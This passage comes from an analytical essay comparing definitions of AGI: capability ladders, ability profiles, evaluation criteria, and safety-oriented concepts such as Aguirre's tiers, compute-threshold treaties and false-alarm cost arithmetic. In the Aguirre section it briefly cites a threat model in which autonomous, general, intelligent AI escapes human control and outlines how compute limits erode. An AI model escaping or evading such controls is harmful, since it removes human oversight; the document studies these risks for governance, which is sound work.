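|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
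| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Emerging AGI" because they judged them competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Todd reports that a 2025 update of the paper kept this rating, and that Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI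 could arrive in five years.

The ladder makes some disagreements about AGI unnecessary, because people who disagree about whether it has arrived could all be right about different levels. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGIs because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues place that idea of AGI at the Emerging level, and put OpenAI's, which concerns replacing human labour, nearer to Virtuoso. They think most other definitions correspond to Competent. In Chalmers's terms this is different-word engineering with modifiers. It works only if people keep the modifiers, and if a company truthfully announced an "Emerging AGI", many readers would remember only "AGI".

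The main weakness for settling claims is the phrase "most cognitive tasks". Suppose a system performs at the Expert level on 70 of 100 tasks and at the Emerging level on the other 30. If "most" means 60 tasks, the system is an Expert AGI. If "most" means 90, the system is an Emerging AGI, two levels lower. Morris and colleagues think the share should be very high but probably below 100%, because people can't do everything either. They leave the exact share and the list of tasks to later research.

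"Levels of AGI" lets a critic show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached the level takes longer, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. The paper therefore calls for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If the system keeps passing, testers can assume that any remaining failures are too unusual to matter. This is sensible for research, but a court would want to know when the testers have to stop.

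Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, in six levels: a person doing everything, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and independent agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but a system's owners can still choose a lower one, as a driving school might prefer a car without automation. Under their definition, a system therefore doesn't have to act independently to count as AGI.

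The other axis is much cruder, since it classes a system as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The objection is a good one, because a program that could do all the work in an accountant's office but couldn't learn anything new would be too broad to count as narrow, yet wouldn't count as general, which requires learning.

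### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus, uses a more exact design. It counts an AI as AGI if it has at least the mental range and skill of "a well-educated adult". It identifies the relevant abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to about a century of mental test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it.

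Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory to machines. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They defined ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and an AI has to score 100% to be AGI.

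| Domain | An example of what it tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a rule from examples | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 2% | 4% |
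| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after someone has rotated it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copying as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
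| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These scores date from October 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Newer models would probably score higher on reasoning. GPT-5 earned only two of the four points for induction, which is finding the rule behind a set of examples, and its successors have done very well on Chollet's grid puzzles, which test something similar. Their scores for long-term memory storage are harder to predict, because they depend on whether a tester counts the software that saves notes between conversations as part of the system.

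Each domain is divided into sub-scores, some with surprising weights. Planning gets 1% of the total, as much as keeping a musical beat. Avoiding invented facts gets 4%, and both models scored zero on it. But the weights affect only how close to AGI a system looks, because a system needs 100% to qualify and any failure rules it out.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined abilities of all such people. But a deaf historian, or a good lawyer who can't tell which of two notes is higher, would score below 100%. The definition compares machines with an educated adult who has no weaknesses, a standard that many educated adults would not meet.

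The way the scores are combined matters to anyone who quotes the percentage as a measure of progress. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes general intelligence to mean adequate ability in every domain, because a person with an extreme deficiency in one usually has serious trouble in life. It compares models under different ways of combining the scores. GPT-5's ten scores, each taken as a share of the points available, have an ordinary average of 57%, which hides its complete inability to store new memories. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage. GPT-4's geometric mean is also zero, so this measure shows none of the improvements developers made in two years.

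Using human tests on machines creates another difficulty. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of testing people shows that the procedures are repeatable, but not that the same question measures the same thing in a machine. For example, a person repeating a list of numbers has to hold them in memory, while a language model still has the list in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and lets testers assess them by hand using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two testers could choose different questions and give the same system different scores.

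Google DeepMind has since published another design that tries to deal with some of this. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

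Testers would give a system several tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers haven't seen, and an independent body would check both the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States) would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For example, they could search the internet if the system could. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

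This is a better procedure than either of its predecessors, but nobody can yet use it to settle a claim. The published profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also set no pass mark. They think even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

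Several people worked on both DeepMind papers, but the reference class changed between them. In 2023 it was adults skilled at the task, and in 2026 it was a cross-section of adults who had finished school. A system could beat half the new sample on every faculty and still be worse than most lawyers at law and most nurses at nursing. The change suits a test of basic mental abilities, but anyone who wrote "human level according to Google DeepMind" into a contract would have to specify which paper.

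### Five tests for a definition

Aguilera Briones designed a tool for comparing how well definitions like these would work for adjudication. A definition scores low, partial or high on each of five criteria.

- Operationalizability: whether competent judges could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result. A definition scores high if others can repeat the test, partial if something important is missing, such as a pass mark, and low if no system could possibly fail.
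- Generality: whether the definition guarantees breadth. It scores high if it fixes a range of different domains in advance or requires a system to cope with conditions it wasn't prepared for, and low if the person making the claim can choose the tasks.
- Explicitness on autonomy: whether the definition takes a clear position. "AGI must set its own goals" and "answering questions is enough" both score high, and silence scores low.
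- Reference standard: whether the definition specifies what to compare the system with. It scores low if someone can pick the comparison after seeing the results.
- Stability: whether the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time. A high score requires a threshold set in advance, a record of every change, and old results that people can still interpret.

A separate audit, which gives no score, looks at who wrote the definition and who stands to gain from it.

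Aguilera Briones sorted definitions into five families by what they measure, scored one example of each, and added the view of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who reject a single definition, as a boundary case. Aguilera Briones then applied the tool to the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The last column gives the result.

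| What the definition measures | Example | Operation-alizability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | A composite of common formulations | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if judges accept the chosen tasks |
| Paid work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
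| Place on a scale | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Profile of abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency | Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Nothing | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Low | – | – | – | – | Refuses a yes or no |

The claim passed only under the definition with the weakest scores. Aguilera Briones traces this to the phrase "well-educated adult". The strong claim requires a system to beat the adult at many separate tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require a system to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. A system could meet the first standard without meeting the second, just as a sprinter may beat a decathlete in several events without being able to finish a decathlon. Because the phrase is the same,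 the strong claim sounds as if it meets the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues when it meets only the easier one.

Someone who believes that AGI has arrived could reply that Hendrycks and colleagues chose the wrong standard, because a system that can do most of what educated adults do for a living shouldn't also need a human kind of long-term memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument. But it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, so people should make it openly instead of assuming its conclusion when they announce that AGI has arrived.

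The tool has no total score, which is sensible because totals would be misleading. If high were worth two points, partial one and low none, Levels of AGI would score seven, while Chollet's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues would each score eight. The equal scores would suggest that those two definitions were interchangeable, but they measure different things, and a system could meet one and fail the other. The totals would also hide the fact that Levels of AGI is the only definition in the table with a clear position on autonomy.

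The tool has serious limits, most of which Aguilera Briones acknowledges. One person wrote the criteria, picked the definitions and did the scoring, and nobody has checked whether a second judge would agree. Aguilera Briones also assembled the task-performance definition from various people's statements, so the claim passed under a definition that no organisation has proposed in those words.

Some of the scores look doubtful by the tool's own rules. Levels of AGI scores high for generality, but a high score requires either a range of domains fixed in advance or transfer to unfamiliar conditions. It requires a system to learn new skills, but Morris and colleagues say that the set of tasks is still an open question, so "partial" seems fairer. The composite definition scores low for generality although it requires human performance "across most cognitive tasks", while OpenAI's charter scores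 partial with the similar phrase "most economically valuable work". If a second judge changed both scores to "partial", Levels of AGI and the composite definition would tie on this criterion. The main finding would still hold, because the composite definition has no reference class and no fixed tasks.

The verdicts in the last column are also out of date. They rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, and a judge today would have to consider newer models' much higher scores on Chollet's puzzles and games. The scores for the definitions are much less dated, because they concern the definitions' wording rather than what machines could do.

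### A new claim

The tool is easier to assess on a claim that Aguilera Briones didn't choose. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the linguist Leon Bergen and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin argued that, "by reasonable standards", some AI systems already have general intelligence. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes their main arguments in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and several philosophers replied in the comments. The commentary starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

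Chen and colleagues judge machines as we judge each other. We decide whether other people understand from what they say and do and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. They cite evidence that current systems can pass as human in conversation and perform comparably to experts in some fields, and add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They don't offer a precise test, because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. We can recognise clear cases without one, since humans obviously have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

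This earns a partial score for operationalizability. Some systems, such as the calculator, plainly fail, but two judges could disagree about any unclear case, and those are the cases people argue about. Arbitrariness is not a good reason to leave out a threshold. A voting age of 18 lets officials decide who may vote, even though people don't suddenly become mature on their eighteenth birthday.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a deeper objection in the comments, that behaviour can't define intelligence at all. Like Block, he thinks a machine that looked up all its answers in a table wouldn't be intelligent. He concedes that we judge other people by their behaviour, but says we also know they have human brains. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but once she learns that someone has been filling the shelves with imitations, she would be foolish to trust her eyes. Maudlin thinks that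 knowing how engineers built a chatbot should make us equally careful. When another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, would persuade him, he said no.

Maudlin's point about evidence is convincing, but it doesn't help a judge much, because he offers no test a machine could pass. Morris and colleagues took the opposite view and defined AGI by capabilities. Aguilera Briones's tool can't settle this disagreement, because it assesses whether people can apply a definition, not whether the definition captures what intelligence is.

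The definition also gets a partial score on generality. It demands breadth, but Chen and colleagues give no list of tasks in the passages quoted, and it isn't clear what "cognitive" excludes. Daniel Story noticed the problem in their discussion of whether AGI needs a body. They say it doesn't, because we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. They call the demand for a body "an anthropocentric bias". Story objects that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks humans can do, and controlling one's movements seems to be one of them. The alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, as they hint when they call it separable from general intelligence. Morris and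 colleagues state that exclusion in their principles, which is safer because critics know about it before the argument starts.

The article is very clear about autonomy. Chen and colleagues grant that today's systems don't form goals independently, but they say that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. Will Conner, who says he is no expert, finds their reasoning much too quick. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and he says the article mostly just asserts the opposite.

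The definition itself can sharpen Conner's objection. Humans notice problems that nobody has asked them about and decide which are worth solving. If these are cognitive tasks, an oracle, which does nothing until prompted, fails at them, and Chen and colleagues would have to rely on the word "almost". A high score on this criterion means only that a judge would know how to treat an oracle.

The reference standard gets a low score. "A human" could mean an average adult, an educated adult, an expert or humanity as a whole. No single person can do almost everything that some human can do, so on the last reading individual people would not have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues must reject that reading, since they assume that humans have general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher, questions that assumption. Turing showed that one machine could carry out any computation that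 other machines can, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have said anything similar about intelligence.

The definition also doesn't specify how well a system has to do the tasks, and this affects two further disputes. Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too. Elisa Freschi answers that the machines make different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter adds that a professor can usually tell you which of her answers to distrust, while a model's errors are unpredictable. David Duffy thinks this shows only that models have something like a neurological disorder, and he says people with memory disorders don't lose their general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept this defence, because a system that fails their test for invented facts can't score 100%.

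The other dispute is about learning. Language models need far more examples than children do, but Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but Chollet denies that it is true of intelligence, since for him the faster learner is the more intelligent one. The two sides agree about how much data the models need, but disagree about whether to measure skill or how quickly it is learned.

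Stability also scores low. Without fixed tasks or a pass mark, there is nothing to keep a record of, and the person making the claim can give more weight to whichever evidence looks best that year.

The *Nature* definition therefore scores partial, partial, high, low and low. It does better than the composite definition on autonomy, and also on generality unless a judge repeats Aguilera Briones's strict reading. But independent judges still couldn't be relied on to reach the same verdict. This doesn't show that Chen and colleagues are wrong, and they may not have wanted a definition for judges. Like Turing, they were trying to persuade readers to see these machines differently, and clear cases may be enough for that.

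If they did want a verdict that others could check, they could keep their view that answering questions is enough and add Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties and sample of adults. A system would then have to beat, say, the median person on at least nine of the ten faculties. The numbers would be arbitrary and Maudlin would still object, but he and Chen could run the same test and agree on whether a system had passed.

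## Redesigning "AGI" for safety decisions

Unlike Maudlin and Chen, an official who has to decide whether to tighten security around a new system often can't wait for the result of a test on ten faculties. Aguilera Briones accepts that this decision needs a concept that errs towards applying too early, but doesn't design one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) comes closer by re-engineering a neighbouring concept, "AI safety", from its purposes through to a recommendation. Anyone redesigning "AGI" for safety can try to follow the same steps.

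### Re-engineering "AI safety"

Many AI safety researchers would accept that AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these researchers often work with a narrower idea. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they apply, and its operative concept, which actually guides their decisions. For example, a restaurant's staff may say that they seat people in order of arrival, while always seating regulars first. Similarly, AI safety researchers may say that their field covers every kind of harm and then treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

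Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three candidates, which they call conceptions. As *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) explains, a concept is a general idea that people can widely share, such as justice, and a conception is a specific interpretation of it. The candidates are:

- The Safety Conception: research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems.
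- The Catastrophic Conception: AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception: AI safety applies the methods of safety engineering, in which engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and find ways to reduce them.

They judge these by two purposes. The concept should explain what unites the research people already regard as typical of AI safety, and it should help reduce the harms AI causes.

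Both narrower conceptions serve the first purpose badly because they leave out typical research. The Catastrophic Conception leaves out much of the field's technical work, such as finding out how a model arrives at its answers, which concerns existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. It would also separate problems that have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical work, for instance on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject anything broader than the Safety Conception, because nothing would then hold the field together. Research on how AI could give citizens new forms of political representation is valuable, but it isn't AI safety because it doesn't aim to reduce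 harm.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and politicians consult its experts on the same basis. The other two rule out some projects and experts in advance, so they expect these two communities to prevent less harm. They add that a company could exploit a narrow conception by talking about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

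Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field need not neglect catastrophic risks. Work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, although they suspect it doesn't.

This reply assumes that the broad community ranks its projects well. But the Safety Conception only determines which projects belong to the field, and a field can include all the right projects while its members still rank them badly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that research on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, so a broad field might well shift towards it. Their second purpose, "reducing the harms caused by AI", also favours their answer from the start, because it is almost the same as the Safety Conception. Someone who began with the purpose of preventing human extinction could make the same comparison and choose the Catastrophic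 Conception. The argument about common causes is stronger, and gives people who study different harms a good reason to share conferences and journals, as the paper recommends, whichever harms they think are worst.

### From "AI safety" to "AGI"

The distinction between manifest and operative concepts is useful for "AGI" too. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) mentions leaked documents which reportedly showed that the company's contract with Microsoft defined it as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. An official who relied on OpenAI to announce AGI could have been waiting for the company to reach a revenue target. A dangerous system that the company never sold would not have met the contract's definition.

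Harding and Kirk-Giannini's preference for a broad definition doesn't carry over so easily to "AGI". An equally broad definition would cover any AI system that could harm someone, including a spam filter that hides an email from a hospital. Breadth does little harm in a research field, because a conference that accepts an irrelevant paper wastes an hour of its audience's time. But a regulator who puts a harmless system under emergency controls may deprive people of it for months.

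Their first purpose is also hard to reuse, because a definition of AI safety can try to unite typical research projects, whereas people don't agree on a single example of AGI. Someone defining AGI to guide precautions could instead start from cases where nearly everyone would want them, such as a system that can break into a power company's network without help, and ask what makes those cases dangerous. The main proposals differ in whether they emphasise autonomy, impact, scale or the danger itself.

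### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Like Aguilera Briones, he objects that "human-level" leaves open which humans and which abilities, so he defines AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He writes the term as "A-G-I" in his essay, and TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, a report of an interview with him, uses "autonomous general intelligence". This falls between same-word and different-word engineering because it changes the words but keeps the initials. The term keeps its prominence, but a reader who sees only "AGI" won't notice that the meaning has changed.

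Autonomy is the new property. Aguirre told TWiT that today's AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", which leaves the decisions to people. Chen and colleagues said that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and Aguirre could agree, because he is asking what makes a system dangerous. He thinks the combination of all three properties would let machines replace people altogether and escape human control.

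Aguirre uses two thresholds. A "full" AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at least as well as experts do, without supervision. He admits that no human being could do this, so it would make a very late alarm. His proposed rules begin much earlier, when a system is "strong" in one or more of the properties:

- Strong autonomy means that it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much supervision, or that someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars qualify and GPT-4 doesn't.
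- Strong generality means that it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies and AlphaFold doesn't.
- Strong intelligence means that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies and GPT-4 doesn't.

The more of these properties a system has, the more its developer must do. The main requirement is a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

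| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a switch nobody can remove for shutting the system down |

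Aguirre would ban training or using AI systems above a fixed amount of computing until countries agreed to lift the limit. He would also make developers of systems strong in all three properties liable for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers weren't at fault. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for an exemption.

The best models of 2026 can work on a software project for hours and are probably strong in all three properties, though few people would call them "full" AGI. The rules would therefore apply before most people thought AGI had arrived, as a safety trigger should.

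Counting properties misses some dangers, however. An AI with an expert's knowledge of viruses that does nothing else and acts only on request is strong in just one property, so its developer would have no duties before training it. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a system should probably be in a higher tier. The wording may also put too many systems in the top tier. In another footnote, Aguirre says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. If so, the words "could easily make it do so" would cover nearly every such system, and very few would count as strong in generality and intelligence alone.

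### Impact and scale

"Transformative AI" classifies AI by its impact, the feature relevant to safety here, and leaves open what the system is like. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016, roughly for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The concept can cover a collection of narrow programs that together transform the economy, which most definitions of AGI would exclude. This makes it useful for someone deciding whether to fund research years in advance.

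A definition of AGI based on transformative impact would give poor warning of danger, because people can often confirm a revolution only after it has happened. Impact also depends on what people do with a system. A model that its developer keeps on a private server hasn't transformed anything yet, even if it could help someone start an epidemic. And a change on that scale could be mostly good, so the definition doesn't distinguish systems that need precautions from those people should welcome.

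Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, partly because he found "AGI" imprecise. He described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote worker does and to spend days or weeks on a task alone. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

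Amodei's concept includes scale, which the others mostly leave out. A thousand competent hackers who never sleep may be more dangerous than one brilliant hacker, and a definition based on testing a single copy would not capture that difference. But his essay was mainly about the benefits of AI, and his description works better as a picture of the future than as a trigger for safety decisions. It combines so many demanding features that a system could lack one or two and still be dangerous. For example, an AI that was only as good as an ordinary virologist would not meet his standard.

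Amodei's phrase also shows why a limit needs more than a vivid name. Aguirre cites it in a note to his description of superintelligence, which begins with many AGIs working together at 100 times human speed. Amodei's "powerful AI" is therefore close to what Aguirre wants governments to prohibit.

### Superintelligence in calls for limits

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures in July 2026. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the institute had earlier asked for a "pause". That request, made in a 2023 letter, concerned systems more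 powerful than GPT-4, which meant the next generation of models.

The newer term, "superintelligence," sets a much higher bar, so the statement covers only systems that outperform everyone at almost everything. This leaves useful tools alone, which probably makes people more willing to sign. But it also excludes a system that outperforms all humans at hacking and biology and does badly at poetry. The statement also doesn't specify when the development of superintelligence begins, so a company could say that its next model was only a better assistant, and nobody could use the definition to refute this in advance.

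*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes superintelligence in its introduction as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but its draft treaty defines it by danger, as any AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition has the right target, since a system that could do this deserves precautions whatever else it can't do, but it is useless as a test because nobody could safely find out whether a system meets it.

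So the treaty uses a second concept as its trigger. It prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. It treats anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the destruction of humanity is the manifest concept and the amount of computing is the operative one. The treaty states both concepts, and the mismatch between them is deliberate.

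The proposed limit covers far more systems than the dangerous ones it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is four times the limit, although hardly anyone thinks DeepSeek-R1 could destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. Aguirre's limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, and no developer had trained a model that large when he wrote.

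Any fixed limit also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study which found that image-recognition programs needed about 2.5 times less computing each year to reach the same performance. If that held for all AI, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would need only 10²⁴ in about two and a half years, and would escape the treaty's ban. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some research on better algorithms and letting the head of the treaty's technical body immediately lower the limit for up to thirty days if waiting would be a security risk.

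The amount of computation used to train a model is a better guide to its general ability than to its specialised ability. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. AlphaFold therefore used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one-fiftieth of the level at which the treaty's monitoring would start. AlphaFold is useful to biologists, but a model that designed dangerous viruses would also go unmonitored if it were trained with the same amount of computation.

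### What a false alarm is worth

These proposals disagree partly about how many harmless systems it is worth flagging to catch a dangerous one. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, of which 5 are dangerous. A broad concept flags 20 systems, including all 5 dangerous ones, so it raises 15 false alarms and misses nothing. A strict concept flags 4 systems, of which 3 are dangerous, so it raises one false alarm and misses 2 dangerous systems. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the total cost depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous system:

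| Cost of each miss | Total cost, broad concept | Total cost, strict concept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1 + (2 × 2) = 5 |
| 7 | 15 | 1 + (2 × 7) = 15 |
| 50 | 15 | 1 + (2 × 50) = 101 |

The broad concept raises 14 more false alarms and avoids 2 misses, or 7 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. It is therefore the better choice when missing a dangerous system is more than 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If precautions also burden dangerous systems, as much as they burden safe ones, the threshold rises to 8.

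Someone who fears human extinction will set the loss from a miss far above 7, and might want to flag all 100 systems. That would be pointless in the example, where the broad concept already catches every dangerous system, but real officials can't be sure of that. If there were a 1% chance that one dangerous system was among the 80 unflagged ones, flagging them all would impose a loss of about 80 units and prevent an expected 0.01 misses. That would be worthwhile only if the loss from a miss exceeded about 8,000 units. Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, would presumably say it does.

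But the harm from a false alarm may not be small. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own treaty would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some opportunities for authoritarian governments. If each false alarm did 3 units of harm, the broad concept would be worthwhile only when a miss did more than 21. The calculation can't determine which concept is right, but two people who disagree about a definition can use it to check whether they disagree about how bad it would be to be wrong.

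### Do alarms wear out?

The calculation assumes that officials act on every alarm. But three-quarters of the broad concept's alarms are false, so officials may start to ignore them, just as people take the battery out of an oversensitive smoke alarm. Officials are more likely to keep taking a strict concept's alarms seriously, because three-quarters of those are correct.

Suppose officials act on all of the strict concept's alarms but only 80% of the broad concept's, chosen at random. Under the broad concept, they then act on 12 false alarms and miss one dangerous system on average. The broad concept is still better, but only if a miss causes a loss of more than 11 units. If officials act on only 60% of its alarms, they miss two dangerous systems on average, as many as under the strict concept, and still act on more false alarms. The strict concept is then better however bad a miss would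 be.

So the objection is serious, especially for people who fear catastrophe. They can't answer it by insisting that missing a real danger would be very bad, because an alarm doesn't help if officials ignore it. How quickly officials would tire of alarms depends on people and institutions, so we can't work it out by arithmetic.

A better answer is to make the first response to a flag less burdensome. If a flag led only to registration and an inspection, and a false alarm did a fifth of a unit of harm, the broad concept would be worth using once a miss did more than 1.4 units of harm, provided that the inspectors recognised the dangerous systems. Officials would also have less reason to ignore a flag that didn't oblige them to shut anything down. Aguirre's tiers work roughly like this, because a system that is strong in two properties needs only to be registered before training. The treaty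 has a similar step between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where developers can go ahead if they get approval and accept monitoring.

### Naming the dangers instead

Officials could also replace the general concept with a list of the abilities they fear, such as designing a virus, breaking into a protected network or automating AI research. Evaluators can test for each of these, and the results show which precautions to take. A laboratory whose model can help make a pathogen needs different safeguards from one whose model can hack a bank, but the term "AGI" doesn't distinguish between them. Aguirre's footnote about virology also supports using a list, since a list would catch a narrow system that people would underrate if they judged it by his three properties.

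The drawback is that a list covers only the abilities its writers thought of. Aguirre thinks larger general models will almost certainly have new abilities, and that it is hard to predict which ones. Narrow definitions have a related problem. Scher and colleagues point out that if an agreement covered only machine learning, researchers might develop a different kind of AI to get around it. They therefore define AI broadly, but admit the definition may be too broad and want to refine it so that it clearly excludes programs such as spellcheckers. Some dangers also come from a combination of abilities. A system that writes convincing emails, manages money and makes long-term plans might be able to run a large fraud without help, even if it has no ability on the list.

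A list can therefore behave like the strict concept in the example, with few false alarms and some serious misses. But officials can combine a list with the broad concept. Suppose one of the 5 dangerous systems is a narrow virology model, and the broad concept still flags 20 systems but misses that one. The total loss is then 16 units from false alarms plus the loss from one miss. Adding a list that flags the virology model and one more harmless system brings the total to 17 units, with no misses. The combination is better than the broad concept alone if a miss causes a loss of more than 1 unit.

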